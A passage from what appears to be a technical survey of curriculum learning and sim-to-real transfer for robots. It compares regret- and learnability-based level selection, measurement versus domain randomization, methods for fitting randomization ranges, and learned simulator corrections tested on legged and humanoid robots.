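All the regret scores in these experiments were exact, so poor estimates cannot explain the failures. But Beukman and colleagues deliberately built the tasks to contain irreducible regret, and they note that it had rarely caused serious trouble in earlier benchmarks. One reason is that inaccurate regret estimates select the same levels with irreducible regret less consistently. Better estimates could therefore make the problem more common. ReMiDi also requires knowing which observation sequences each level can produce, which is often impractical.

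Learnability can have a similar problem. An agent that turns at random in a T-maze succeeds half the time, so the maze keeps the maximum score of 0.25 indefinitely. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) warns about levels whose outcome depends on luck, and suggests also measuring whether the success rate is changing. Such a level would show no progress and lose its priority. The hidden levers are less of a problem, because a success rate of 1 in 64 gives a learnability of only 0.015.

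### Telling hard levels from impossible ones

Both common regret estimates tend to give low scores to levels that the agent has not yet solved, however much it might learn from them later. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, try to identify hard levels from what happens during failed attempts. If the agent reaches a point where its prospects are better than they were at the start, some policy could do better by repeating the same moves and continuing from there. In an environment without randomness, and with correct values,

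regret ≥ maxₜ [ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹rₜ₋₁ + γᵗV(sₜ) ] − V(s₀),

where sₜ is the situation at step t. Suppose an agent enters a maze with a 20% chance of success, finds a key that raises its chance to 70%, and then gets lost. Ignoring discounting, its regret is at least 0.5. Positive value loss with λ = 1 would score this attempt as zero, because the outcome was worse than every prediction. The full method, called maximised negative advantage, combines estimates over different numbers of steps and averages them along the attempt.

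The score can be misleading when the agent overestimates its chance of success. If it estimates a 70% chance in a maze whose goal is sealed off, its failure would produce a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved.

This rule removes impossible levels but can also discard levels that are merely hard. If an agent has a 1% chance of solving a level, it will fail ten attempts in a row 90% of the time. It would need 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. The risk is greatest early in training, when the agent has solved almost no hard levels. The generator may produce a level similar to a discarded one after the agent has improved.

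The method still did well on mazes where a locked door sometimes blocked the way to the goal. Few random mazes require the key, but those that do demand an extra skill. Prioritized level replay performed extremely poorly with either of the older estimates and much better with the new one. Selection by learnability also did badly. Mead and colleagues suggest this is because it considers only the final outcome of each attempt. The best results came from combining the new estimate with a trained generator that builds each maze while the agent explores it, so the generator learns which parts caused trouble. This combination's advantage grew as the training mazes expanded from 13 to 21 squares across, but training took about four times as long as with replay methods.

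Lanier and colleagues instead give the adversary a large penalty for choosing infeasible levels. The designer sets a minimum return, and a level counts as feasible only if some policy can achieve it. The adversary still looks for levels where the agent does worst. In their example, a robot must decide whether to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets without knowing which one holds it. The right-hand cabinet is locked, and the robot is penalized for a failed attempt. An ordinary adversary always hides the bowl in the locked cabinet, so the robot learns never to try. With a penalty of 500 for an infeasible choice, the adversary uses the middle cabinet, which is difficult but accessible, and the robot learns to fetch the bowl.

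In the lava game, this method gave the best worst-case result among reachable goals. The return-minimizing adversary always put the goal in the lava, so the agent learned to jump in, as it had under random sampling. Selection by regret chose mostly reachable goals but still included some in the lava. An unsolvable level can have regret if some ways of failing are worse than others, and here the penalty is 15 for jumping in at once and 20 for searching. On three simulated robots pushed by random forces, selection by regret or random sampling also worked well at some feasibility thresholds, but the return-minimizing adversary consistently produced conditions in which the robots could not learn.

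Lanier and colleagues decide whether a level is feasible by training a separate policy on that level alone. This is much less likely to reject hard, feasible levels than checking whether the current agent has ever solved them. However, it takes a lot of compute, and a level can still look impossible if the separate policy gets too little training. The designer must also choose the return threshold carefully, because the adversary will avoid any real-world conditions where the best possible return is below it.

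### Building easier versions of hard levels

A level that is currently too hard for an agent can still guide training if a system can build an easier version of it. Mitsides and colleagues use a language model to write levels as computer code for Craftax, a survival game in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. The model can give the agent better equipment, place resources nearby or weaken the enemies, and it removes this help as the agent improves. To choose a starting point, the method looks for levels that the agent solves at least half the time but whose existing variants the agent solves less than a quarter of the time. It favours those with high learnability.

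After training for 2 billion steps, the agents earned an average return of 48.55 on 1,024 new worlds, compared with 41.59 for the strongest alternative, ordinary training on the game's standard worlds. They defeated two kinds of late-game enemy in 15% and 11% of episodes, while agents trained by other methods never did. Neither prioritized level replay nor selection by learnability improved on ordinary training, which used no selection. Those two methods could choose only among terrain layouts and could not supply armour or weaken an enemy.

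Other versions of the system help explain the gain. The return fell to 42.82 when the language model could set only the goal of each level, and to 41.12 when it received no information about the agent's performance. Choosing the starting level at random lowered the return by only about two points, but success against the two late-game enemies fell to 0.6% and 0.1%. The agent therefore benefited from varied levels only when the model could reshape the world and match it to the agent's current ability.

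That ability was hard to measure because the agent could pursue the game's small early rewards instead of a level's intended goal. A low success rate could therefore mean either that the goal was too hard or that the agent wasn't pursuing it. Mitsides and colleagues fixed this by adding a bonus for completing the goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent average return in the standard game.

### Groups of attempts that all score the same

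The same arithmetic applies when a language model learns by attempting one problem several times. Some training methods score each attempt and subtract the group's average, so the model learns to favour attempts that did better than average. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, every difference is zero and the group provides no signal.

With n independent attempts and a success rate of p, the chance of a group without signal is (1−p)ⁿ + pⁿ. For eight attempts, the chances are:

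| Success rate | All eight fail | All eight succeed | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | almost 0% | 92% |
| 5% | 66% | almost 0% | 66% |
| 20% | 17% | almost 0% | 17% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 95% | almost 0% | 66% | 66% |

The average variance of the scores within a group is p(1−p)(1−1/n), which is learnability multiplied by a constant close to 1. Larger groups help with hard problems. At a success rate of 5%, using 32 attempts instead of eight reduces the share of groups without signal from 66% to 19%, but each problem then takes four times as much compute.

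A simple filter discards groups in which every attempt has the same score and draws new problems until the batch is full. The discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the comparison, but generating their answers has already used compute. At a success rate of 5%, the model must generate about three groups to get one with mixed results.

Choosing problems by their past success rates can avoid some of that waste. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (Foster et al., 2025) does this by favouring questions that a language model answers correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. But past success rates go out of date as the model improves, and permanently removing problems it has never solved is risky. A problem with a 5% success rate has a 29% chance of producing no success in three groups of eight attempts, so a filter that removed unsolved problems at that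 point would often discard one the model could learn to solve.

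## Is it better to measure the real system or to randomize more widely?

Selecting levels by regret or learnability uses no data from the real world. A team that can run the real robot, even for a few minutes, can also use system identification, which estimates the robot's physical parameters from measurements so that the simulator matches it. The policy then trains at the estimated values and doesn't have to compromise between many simulated robots. The case for randomizing widely is that every estimate is somewhat wrong, and a policy tuned to a wrong estimate may fail. A third approach fits the randomization range to real data.

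### How often random sampling comes close to reality

Suppose a simulator has six unknown parameters, and a simulated world counts as close to reality if each parameter falls within a window around its true value that is a tenth as wide as its range. If the parameters are sampled uniformly and independently, each has a one in ten chance of landing in its window. The chance that all six do is (1/10)⁶, or one in a million, so a training run of 100,000 episodes has about a 10% chance of including even one close world.

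*Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument in general form. The chance of sampling a world near the real one shrinks exponentially with the number of parameters, and the guarantee that Chen and colleagues proved for policies with memory depends on that chance. Designers therefore need strong prior knowledge of the real system to choose a good distribution, and measurement can supply that knowledge. If measurements narrow each of the six ranges to a fifth of its original width, and the windows still lie inside, each window covers half of its range and one sampled world in 64 is close to the real one.

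The calculation weakens a guarantee, but it is weak evidence that a policy will fail, because a policy doesn't always need practice near the true values. By the standard above, Peng and colleagues' training with 95 randomized parameters would never have come close to their real puck-pushing arm, yet the policy usually succeeded on it. Many parameters hardly affect the best action, and a neural network can often work in worlds between the ones it trained on.

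Hu and colleagues analyse an alternative that doesn't depend on how often training samples a world close to the real one. It chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across all the simulators. For linear systems with noisy observations, they prove that this policy's real-world regret grows roughly with the square root of the task's length. The proof assumes that one of the simulators matches reality.

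### Measurement against width on a simulated pendulum

Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared measurement and randomization directly. Their "real" system was a second simulator of a motor-driven pendulum. They set its mass to 2.0 and its rod length to 1.5, and hid both values from the training process. The engineer's initial guess was 1.0 for both. Using a simulator let them repeat the experiment far more often than they could have with a physical robot.

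They varied the number of measurement runs and the randomization width w. In each measurement run, random torques moved the hidden pendulum while a noisy sensor recorded its speed. A grid search then found the mass and length that best predicted each next speed. The width set how far training could stray from these estimates. With an estimated mass of 1.8 and w = 0.5, for example, each training episode drew a mass between 0.9 and 2.7. They tested five numbers of measurement runs with five widths and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 250 training runs. They scored every policy on the hidden pendulum, where returns are negative and values nearer zero are better.

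| Measurement runs | Training range | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initial guess only | −771 |
| 0 | All plausible values, 0.3 to 3.0 | −749 |
| 5 | Estimate only | about −420 |
| 10 | Estimate only | −344 |
| 50 | Estimate only | −337 |

Ten measurement runs raised the return by 427, and another 40 added almost nothing. Once there was any measurement data, widening the randomization range never helped. The widest range, w = 0.5, lowered the return by 165 to 198, and even w = 0.2 lowered it by 18 to 35.

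Without measurements, bands centred on the initial guess missed the true mass, because even the widest stopped at 1.5. Rizvi and Tomar therefore also trained a policy on the whole plausible range, which includes the true mass. It scored −749, which was, within the precision of the experiment, no better than training on the wrong guess. So lack of coverage can't explain why training on wide ranges did so badly. Rizvi and Tomar suggest that a single policy for every plausible pendulum is mediocre on any particular one. They also acknowledge that 75,000 training steps may have been too few for the wide ranges, and that the widest bands included pendulums the motor could barely control.

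The parameter estimates were still inaccurate after 50 runs. Their distance from the true parameters averaged 0.64, compared with 1.12 for the initial guess. Sensor noise also affected the inputs to the prediction, which biases the fit in a way that more runs don't correct. The policies did well anyway, perhaps because wrong parameter values can compensate for each other. A pendulum's response to torque depends on its mass times its length squared, so a mass of 1.5 on a rod of 1.73 responds to the motor just like the true pendulum, although gravity affects it slightly differently.

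Smaller sweeps, with five repetitions each, tested other conditions:

| Condition | Gain from the full measurement budget | Loss from the widest band at that budget |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 434 | 179 |
| Truth close to the guess | 29 | 39 |
| Truth far from the guess | 377 | 235 |
| Half the sensor noise | 429 | 223 |
| Double the sensor noise | 413 | 106 |

Measuring the real system helped and the widest range hurt in every case. Without data, however, a wider range significantly improved the return when the true value was far from the guess, because only a wide range came near it. The widest range also hurt less when the sensor was noisier, possibly because a wide range does less harm around a poorer estimate.

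Wider randomization uses no robot time because it happens entirely in simulation. The experiment therefore shows whether a team with a given amount of data should also randomize, rather than how to divide a budget between measurement and randomization. It also excluded structural mismatch by design, since the training simulator used the same equations as the hidden pendulum and only two parameters were unknown. Rizvi and Tomar restrict their advice to parameters that a team can identify within its simulator. They expect wider randomization to be more useful against effects such as backlash, which no choice of mass and length can reproduce.

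### What theory predicts for linear systems

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, studied the same choice mathematically. They consider systems of the form

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + noise,

where x is the state, u is the control input, and A and B are unknown matrices. The controller is a matrix K that sets u = Kx, and its cost is the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, which penalizes large deviations and large inputs. A team runs N experiments with random inputs and estimates A and B by least squares. It can then choose K in three ways:

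- Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as the truth and uses the best controller for it.
- Robust control draws a confidence region around the estimate, which very probably contains the truth, and minimizes the largest excess cost anywhere in the region.
- Domain randomization minimizes the average cost over a distribution around the estimate.

Excess cost is the difference between a controller's cost and the lowest possible cost. When data are plentiful, the proved bounds on excess cost for all three methods fall in proportion to 1/N. The typical error in the estimate shrinks like 1/√N, and near the best controller the excess cost grows with the square of that error. Four times as much data therefore halves the error and cuts the excess cost to a quarter.

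The methods differ in the constant that multiplies 1/N. Let F measure how much one experiment reveals about the parameters, and H how steeply the loss rises with errors in them. Up to fixed factors, certainty equivalence and domain randomization have the constant tr(HF⁻¹), which adds up the losses from errors in different directions. Earlier work proved that no method can achieve a better rate. For robust control, the bound is d‖HF⁻¹‖, which treats errors in all d directions as if they were as harmful as errors in the worst one. If three directions contribute losses of 10, 1 and 1, the trace is 12 and the robust control bound is 30. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that robust control's caution really does make it less efficient in this way, but they haven't proved it.

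Domain randomization matches the best rate only if its range shrinks as data accumulate. The bound on its excess cost includes the term 2 tr(VH), where V is the variance of the training distribution. An invented example with one parameter shows what happens to V if the range always extends to twice the typical error on either side of the estimate, compared with a range that always extends 0.5 either way:

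| Experiments | Typical error | Variance of the shrinking range | Variance of the fixed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.053 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.013 | 0.083 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.083 |

The variance of the shrinking range falls in proportion to 1/N, as does the unavoidable loss from estimation error. The fixed range leaves a term in the bound that more data cannot remove. The bound is smallest when the range has zero width, but Fujinami and colleagues want some protection against bad estimates, so they propose sampling uniformly from the confidence region used in robust control. That region is wide when data are scarce and narrows fast enough to preserve the 1/N rate.

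### When the estimate is poor

An example from the same paper shows why that protection matters. Take a system with one state, xₜ₊₁ = 1.05xₜ + uₜ + noise, in which any deviation grows by 5% per step unless the controller corrects it. The cost function penalizes control inputs heavily, so the best controller corrects as gently as it can. Suppose the estimated growth factor is 1.01 instead of 1.05. The certainty-equivalent controller is then uₜ = −0.0424xₜ. It would shrink deviations by about 3% per step in the estimated system, but in the real one they grow by 0.76% per step, doubling roughly every 90 steps, so the long-run cost is infinite.

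Suppose the team randomizes the growth factor between 0.95 and 1.07. Any controller that fails to stabilize a noticeable share of these systems has an infinite average cost, so training must produce a correction of at least 0.07x. This lowers the real growth factor to 0.98 or less, so the system is stable. Robust control over the same range also stabilizes the real system.

The theory only partly captures this advantage. Each bound applies only after a minimum amount of data, called the burn-in. The proved burn-in for robust control can be far shorter than for certainty equivalence, especially when one controller can stabilize a wide range of systems around the true one. The proved burn-in for domain randomization is longer than both. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that its true burn-in lies between the other two, but they could not rule out a randomized controller that does well across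 most of a wide range of systems and very badly near the real one.

Their experiments support the conjecture. Across 500 repetitions, randomization and robust control needed fewer experiments than certainty equivalence to stabilize a system with three states. As data accumulated, randomization overtook robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence. They also tested a pendulum with a controller that repeatedly planned ahead. Planning for the average over several sampled models beat planning for the best estimate when data were scarce, and the two methods improved at the same rate afterwards.

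### Reconciling the two pendulum results

Randomizing around an estimate helped on one pendulum when data was scarce and never helped on the other. The most important difference between the two experiments is probably the width of the randomization band. Rizvi and Tomar set their bands as a fixed fraction of the estimate, so the w = 0.5 band was as wide after 50 measurement runs as after five. Under the linear theory, a fixed band should hurt more, relative to the best achievable result, as the estimate improves. Nobody tested whether a band that shrinks with more data would have matched the point estimate on their pendulum.

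The two studies may also differ in what counts as little data. Five runs of a pendulum provide many readings for only two unknown numbers, so even the smallest nonzero amount of data may have been too much for wider randomization to help. It helped only with no data and a poor initial guess, which is when the theory would predict the most benefit.

The consequences of mistakes also differed. A linear system that the controller fails to stabilize has an infinite cost, so it is worth randomizing to guard against that failure. Rizvi and Tomar's pendulum had a speed limit and short episodes, which limited how much return a bad policy could lose. The return also levelled off while the parameters were still wrong, so the remaining error apparently mattered little for control, and randomization had little left to guard against.

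However, the linear theory doesn't fully describe their experiment. It assumes exact measurements of the state, whereas their noisy sensor biased the estimates. With biased estimates, the confidence region can shrink around the wrong values as data accumulates and exclude the true ones. The theory also assumes that training finds the best controller for each range, which a fixed number of reinforcement learning steps may not do.

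Both studies support measuring first when the simulator represents a parameter and the data can determine its value. Neither supports keeping a wide range after good measurements, which is consistent with the Laikago study's advice to randomize only parameters that tests show to matter. They don't cover structural mismatch, which Fujinami and colleagues also leave open.

### How much the choice of range matters

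Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019) asked whether choosing a better distribution would improve transfer in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*. They trained a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker in the DART simulator and treated MuJoCo as the real world. The initial distribution was centred on DART's default masses, damping and gravity, with a variance of 1 for each parameter. An optimizer then repeatedly adjusted the means and variances, trained new policies, and scored them in MuJoCo.

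| Robot | Randomized parameters | Average gain in return | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 9 | 102% | 28% |
| Walker | 15 | 80% | 19% |

All five repetitions improved on the initial distribution for both robots, even though the two simulators compute motion differently and no parameter setting could make them match exactly. But the initial distribution was an easy baseline to beat because it gave every parameter the same variance, whatever its scale. The optimizer also changed the distribution's centre and width together, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered.

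### Three ways to fit the range

SimOpt, from *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (Chebotar, Handa and colleagues, 2018), adjusts the distribution of simulation parameters to make simulated behaviour match real behaviour. It trains a policy on an initial distribution, then runs that policy on the real robot and in many sampled simulations. It shifts the distribution towards parameters whose simulated movements resemble the real ones, limits how far the distribution can move in one update, and then trains again. The distribution can also include correlations between parameters, which independent ranges cannot express. On one robot, the fitted distribution showed that joint compliance and damping partly offset each other.

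A simulated drawer-opening task shows SimOpt's advantage over starting with a wide distribution. When the cabinet's position varied with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the robot learned to open the drawer. At 10 cm, it reached the handle but never opened the drawer. SimOpt started with a narrow distribution of positions and shifted it to match a cabinet 15 cm away in three rounds, or 22 cm away in five. On real robots, each round needed only three trials.

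BayRn doesn't compare movements at all. Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, treat the choice of distribution as a search for the highest real-world return:

φ* = the φ with the largest J_real(π_φ), where π_φ = the policy with the largest average return when ξ is drawn from p_φ.

Here φ contains the means and variances of the simulator's parameters. BayRn trains policies for a few values of φ, measures their real returns, and fits a statistical model that predicts the return for untried values. It then tries the most promising φ and repeats the process. It needs only a score from each real trial, so it works even when the robot records no trajectory. The fitted parameters don't have to be physically correct as long as the resulting policy works. However, a low score can result from either a badly chosen distribution or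 a failed training run, and BayRn cannot distinguish between them.

In contrast to the pendulum result, Muratore and colleagues also found that policies trained at the manufacturers' parameter values failed on two real tasks, even though BayRn's final averages for one of the robots differed from those values by less than 10%. This is evidence against trusting a data sheet, but it doesn't test measurement, because nobody had fitted those values to the robot's movements.

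DROPO (Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) uses a fixed set of recordings and never needs to run a half-trained policy on the robot. For each recorded moment, it sets the simulator to the real state, repeats the real actions under many sampled parameters, and collects the predicted next states. It then adjusts the mean and spread of each parameter to make the real next states as likely as possible.

Measuring fit by probability gives the range its width. If a method instead minimizes the average squared prediction error, the range should always collapse to a single point, because the average error over several parameter settings can't be lower than the error of the best one. Probability also penalizes overconfidence. If r is the prediction error and s² the variance of the predictions, the quantity to minimize is log s² + r²/s², which is smallest when s² = r². A simulator that always misses by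 2 therefore gets a standard deviation of 2, if varying its parameters can produce that much spread.

Tiboni and colleagues tested this on a simulated hopper. When the simulator was correct, DROPO recovered the true masses, and the spread of its estimates shrank to the lowest value allowed. They then made the torso 1 kg too light and prevented the fit from correcting it. DROPO shifted the masses of the other three body parts and gave them standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.8 kg. The resulting policies performed almost as well as policies trained on the true robot. DROID, which minimizes squared error, converged to a single estimate of the masses, and its policies transferred much worse. A third method, BayesSim, gave standard deviations of about 1.5 kg, and its policies had a slower, overcautious gait.

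A range fitted to data can therefore compensate for some structural mismatch, but the designer still influences its width. In DROPO, the designer sets how much of the prediction error to attribute to sensor noise. If this setting is too low, the range widens to account for the noise, and if it is too high, the range collapses to a point.

In a simulated pushing task, even untuned wide ranges beat DROID's point estimates, the opposite of what happened on the pendulum. The recordings came from boxes whose mass and friction varied from one push to the next, so no single estimate could describe them all. Variation of this kind is a good reason to keep a range after measuring. DROPO also beat DROID when a real arm pushed a single box, but its standard deviation for the mass was only about 0.1 grams, so its advantage probably came from better average values rather than from a wider range.

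*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) proves that the collapse to a point under a correct simulator holds for likelihood-based fitting in general. The proof assumes that the simulator can represent the real system and that the data distinguish that system from every other setting or mixture of settings. Under these ideal conditions, the fitted distribution converges to the true parameters and its width shrinks to zero as data accumulate, so fitting the range eventually becomes system identification.

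### Comparing the methods with ten seconds of data

*Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark* (Tiboni, Arndt and colleagues, 2023) compared the methods on four simulated robots with between 4 and 30 unknown parameters. Each method could collect at most five short trajectories from the target robot, about ten seconds in all. Only BayRn also started with the target-robot scores of ten policies trained on randomly chosen ranges. The study repeated the tests with sensor noise, and again with some parameters fixed at 20% below their true values.

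DROPO did best overall and often needed only one trajectory, but it requires a measurement of the robot's complete state, takes longer to run, and needs careful tuning of its noise setting. SimOpt solved all four tasks within five trajectories when there was no noise or fixed error. On the humanoid, either noise or fixed error could make it fail, because a poor intermediate policy collected uninformative data, which led to a worse distribution and another poor policy. Muratore and colleagues saw the same cycle on real hardware. BayRn performed poorly with eight or more unknown parameters despite its ten extra scores, because its kind of statistical model doesn't handle that many well. On the hopper with a wrongly fixed mass, however, it outperformed every other method, probably because it optimized the return directly and didn't need the simulator to match the data, though the extra scores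 may also have helped.

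## What do real robots gain from a more accurate simulator?

The pendulum budget study used a second simulator in place of the real world, so only two numbers had to be corrected by measurement. A real robot also has motors that weaken under load, gears that lag and cameras that shift. Several teams have tested on hardware whether modelling such details helps more than randomizing around them. Policies trained with the more accurate model usually performed better, but almost all of those that did had also trained with some randomization.

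### Choosing movements that reveal the robot's properties

In *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) attached a 4.7 kg payload to a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot about three times as heavy as the payload. The robot then had to jump a set distance, turn 135 degrees in mid-air, and follow commands for speed and body tilt.

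The SPI-Active method first has the robot move around under existing walking policies while motion-capture cameras track its body. A search algorithm then tries different values for the body's mass, centre of mass, inertia and motor limits. It replays the recorded commands in the simulator with each set of values and keeps the set whose simulated movements are closest to the real ones.

The second stage collects more informative data. A robot that barely rotates reveals little about its inertia, however long the recording. For a single parameter θ and measurement noise of variance σ², the information in a recording is approximately

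F = (1/σ²) Σₜ (∂xₜ₊₁/∂θ)²,

where ∂xₜ₊₁/∂θ is how much the predicted next state changes when the parameter changes. No unbiased estimate can have a variance below 1/F. A movement three times as sensitive to the parameter gives nine times the information, so the smallest possible standard error falls to a third. SPI-Active searches for speed, tilt and gait commands that make the expected uncertainty small, and a walking policy carries them out for about 40 seconds.

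The table gives errors on the real robots, scaled so that a policy trained on the standard model with moderate randomization has an error of 1. The last row is for the Unitree G1 humanoid.

| Task | Moderate randomization | Wide randomization | First stage of measurement | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward jump | 1.00 | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Turning jump | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
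| Following speed commands | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Tilting on command | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Humanoid speed commands | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.87 | Not tested |

The policies trained with measured values also used moderate randomization, so the experiment compares randomizing around measured values with randomizing around assumed ones. Wide randomization hurt most in the jumps, where precision matters most. In tilting, however, it beat the policy trained after the first stage of measurement. Sobanbabu and colleagues suggest that the first recordings hardly exercised the properties that matter for tilting. After the second stage, the policy trained with measured values did better than wide randomization in tilting too.

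Some of the gain came from a better equation for motor torque. The measured simulator replaces the commanded torque τ with κ·tanh(τ/κ), which limits it smoothly. With κ = 25, a 5 Nm command delivers 4.9 Nm, but a 25 Nm command delivers 19 Nm. In a separate test on the forward jump, fitting κ for each type of motor cut the error by 45% compared with assuming perfect motors. Multiplying every torque by one fitted constant raised the error by 30%.

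Some of the fitted values were physically wrong. The estimated mass rose by only 2.4 kg after the team added a 4.7 kg payload, and two inertia values rose far more than the payload could explain. Sobanbabu and colleagues suspect overfitting. As with the pendulum, inaccurate values still produced good policies.

### Learning a correction to the simulator

Some robot parts behave in ways that a simulator cannot match just by adjusting its parameters. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025) used a Unitree B2, a 60 kg four-legged robot, with an arm on its back. The arm's joints use harmonic drives, which are compact gears with lag, hysteresis and friction that varies nonlinearly with speed. The team rewarded the robot for throwing a ball as far as possible, so a policy could increase its reward by exploiting any simulated motor that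 was stronger or faster than the real one.

Their unsupervised actuator network is a small neural network that adds a corrective torque to each simulated arm joint. They fitted and used it as follows:

1. They drove each real joint with square and sine waves for about 50 seconds, then drove all the joints with random torques for about five minutes. They recorded the torques and the resulting movements.
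2. They set the simulator to a recorded state and replayed the recorded torques. The simulated arm drifted away from the real one.
3. At every 5-millisecond step, the network read a joint's position and velocity errors over the last 100 milliseconds and added a torque. It earned more reward the closer the simulated joint came to its recorded position. The team used reinforcement learning because the robot has no torque sensors, so nobody knew the right correction in advance.
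4. Training ran over 20-second stretches of recording, so the network also had to keep small errors from building up.
5. The team trained the throwing policy in the corrected simulator and then ran it on the real arm.

The correction belongs only in the simulator. Suppose a real motor delivers 80% of the torque a policy commands, while the simulated motor delivers all of it. For a command of 10 Nm, a good correction subtracts 2 Nm, so the simulated joint also gets 8 Nm. The policy learns to command 12.5 Nm when it needs 10. The real motor turns that command into 10 Nm. Applying the correction on the robot too would reduce the torque twice, to 8 Nm.

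In the main comparison, the team fixed the arm to a base and trained throwing policies with six versions of the simulator. The policy from the default simulator never threw the ball. Randomizing the joints' properties gave unstable behaviour on the real arm, even with a module that estimated those properties during the throw. Fitting friction, damping and motor inertia to recordings produced throws that were promising in simulation but transferred less well, as did an earlier kind of learned motor model that estimates torque from electric current. The new network gave the longest real throws and the smallest difference between simulated and real distance. The full robot, also using its legs, threw a 100-gram ball about 20 metres.

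The team kept randomizing motor settings and strengths for the legs, which have simpler motors, but did not randomize the arm's joint properties. The choice between modelling and randomizing can therefore differ between parts of the same robot.

Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, apply the same idea to a whole humanoid, the Unitree G1, which imitates athletes' movements from video. A first policy, trained with ordinary randomization, performs the movements imperfectly on the real robot. The team records these attempts and fits a correction Δ that changes the simulated action:

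next state = f_sim( s, a + Δ(s, a) ),

where s is the robot's state and a the action. They then freeze Δ, continue training the policy in the corrected simulator and run the result on the robot without Δ. If the real legs are too weak for a jump, Δ weakens the simulated leg actions until the simulated jump fails as well, and the policy can practise with realistic legs. ASAP tracked movements more accurately than parameter fitting, randomization or a learned correction of the predicted state.

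ASAP's correction depends on the state of the whole body, so it can compensate for errors in contact and balance as well as in the motors. It can also more easily memorize details of the recorded movements. Fey and colleagues gave their network only the recent history of one joint at a time, partly to prevent this memorization.

### When the robot cannot observe the cause

A correction that uses only the robot's sensor readings has trouble with hidden causes. Suppose a ball rolls loose in a box on the robot's back. The same posture and action can lead to different movements depending on where the ball is, and a model without that information will predict the average of those movements.

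In *World Translation*, Yao, Chang and Chen (2026) get the missing information from the simulator. The simulated ball has a definite position, so the outcome of each simulated step already includes the ball's effect. Their method extracts that effect and translates it into the effect the ball would have had on the real robot. They collected 20 minutes of data from a real Go2 carrying such a box and continued training the policy in the translated simulator.

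With the method, the real robot's error in turning speed was 0.18 radians per second, compared with 0.25 for the original policy and 0.33 for a policy trained further with randomized physics. Randomization thus did worse than no adaptation. The policy trained with randomized physics also used 22% less power than the original, which Yao and colleagues attribute to overcaution. They don't report how much results varied across repeated runs, so the size of these differences is uncertain. The simulator must already include a ball, because the method can only correct how an effect shows up in the robot's movement.

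### Correcting the policy with two minutes of data

Real data can also improve part of the policy directly, without changing the simulator. *FADA* (Xie, Sobanbabu and colleagues, 2026) divides a humanoid's policy into two networks. A planner predicts the sensor readings the robot should have over the next six control steps, and an inverse dynamics model chooses the action that should produce them. FADA freezes the planner and updates only the inverse dynamics model, because carrying a heavy bag changes the effort a footstep needs much more than it changes the footstep the robot should take.

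The update needs no rewards or expert demonstrations. Suppose a robot tries to walk straight across a slope and drifts left. The recording of this failed attempt is still a correct example of which actions cause a leftward drift on that slope. About two minutes of such recordings were enough for each task.

The comparison policy had memory and had trained with randomization, but it did not learn from real data. On a slope, the G1 completed its path in none of five trials with that policy and in four of five with FADA. A Booster T1 humanoid pulled a 6 kg laundry basket over the finish line in none of five trials with the comparison policy and in all five with FADA. In two tasks with uneven payloads and one on soft mats, FADA reduced the error by 13 to 20%. Before its update, the two-part policy succeeded in only one of five trials on each of the first two tasks, so most of the improvement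 there came from the real data. The soft mats tested a condition missing from the training simulator, which had no ground that deformed.

### Systems that model and randomize

The combination goes back at least to *Sim-to-Real* (2018), in which Tan, Zhang and colleagues taught a small four-legged robot called Minitaur to trot and gallop. They took one robot apart, weighed its pieces and measured its motor friction. They also added to the simulator a delay between sensing and acting, and a motor model in which torque levels off at high current.

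They trained 100 trotting controllers in each of three ways, chose the three from each group that scored highest in simulation, and ran each of those three times on the robot. Controllers trained in the default simulator did well in simulation but badly on the robot, and adding random pushes to that simulator did not fix this. With the improved simulator and random pushes together, controllers performed about as well on the robot as in simulation. Controllers failed on the robot when the simulator left out either the motor model or the delay.

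Randomization still helped once the simulator was good. In a further test, it narrowed the gap between simulation and the real robot whether the policy observed 12 quantities or only 4. With four, the robot stayed upright and covered more than three metres in all nine runs. Tan and colleagues used their measurements to set the randomization ranges. They varied mass by only 20% because they had weighed the parts, and inertia by 50% because they had estimated it from the parts' shapes. Even with these ranges, randomization lowered the average return across the simulated test conditions, though it made performance more consistent.

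*VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025) trained a G1 on a much harder task. Using a colour camera, the robot had to walk between two tables, put down one object, pick up another and turn round. To model its three-fingered hands, which have high-ratio gears, the team recorded a real hand closing and opening, replayed the commands in simulation, and fitted the fingers' stiffness, damping and motor inertia. They also aligned the simulated camera with the real one, then randomized its position along with lighting, materials, image quality and delay.

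The robot succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive real trials. A human expert who controlled the same robot remotely succeeded every time but took slightly longer per cycle, and a beginner succeeded 73% of the time.

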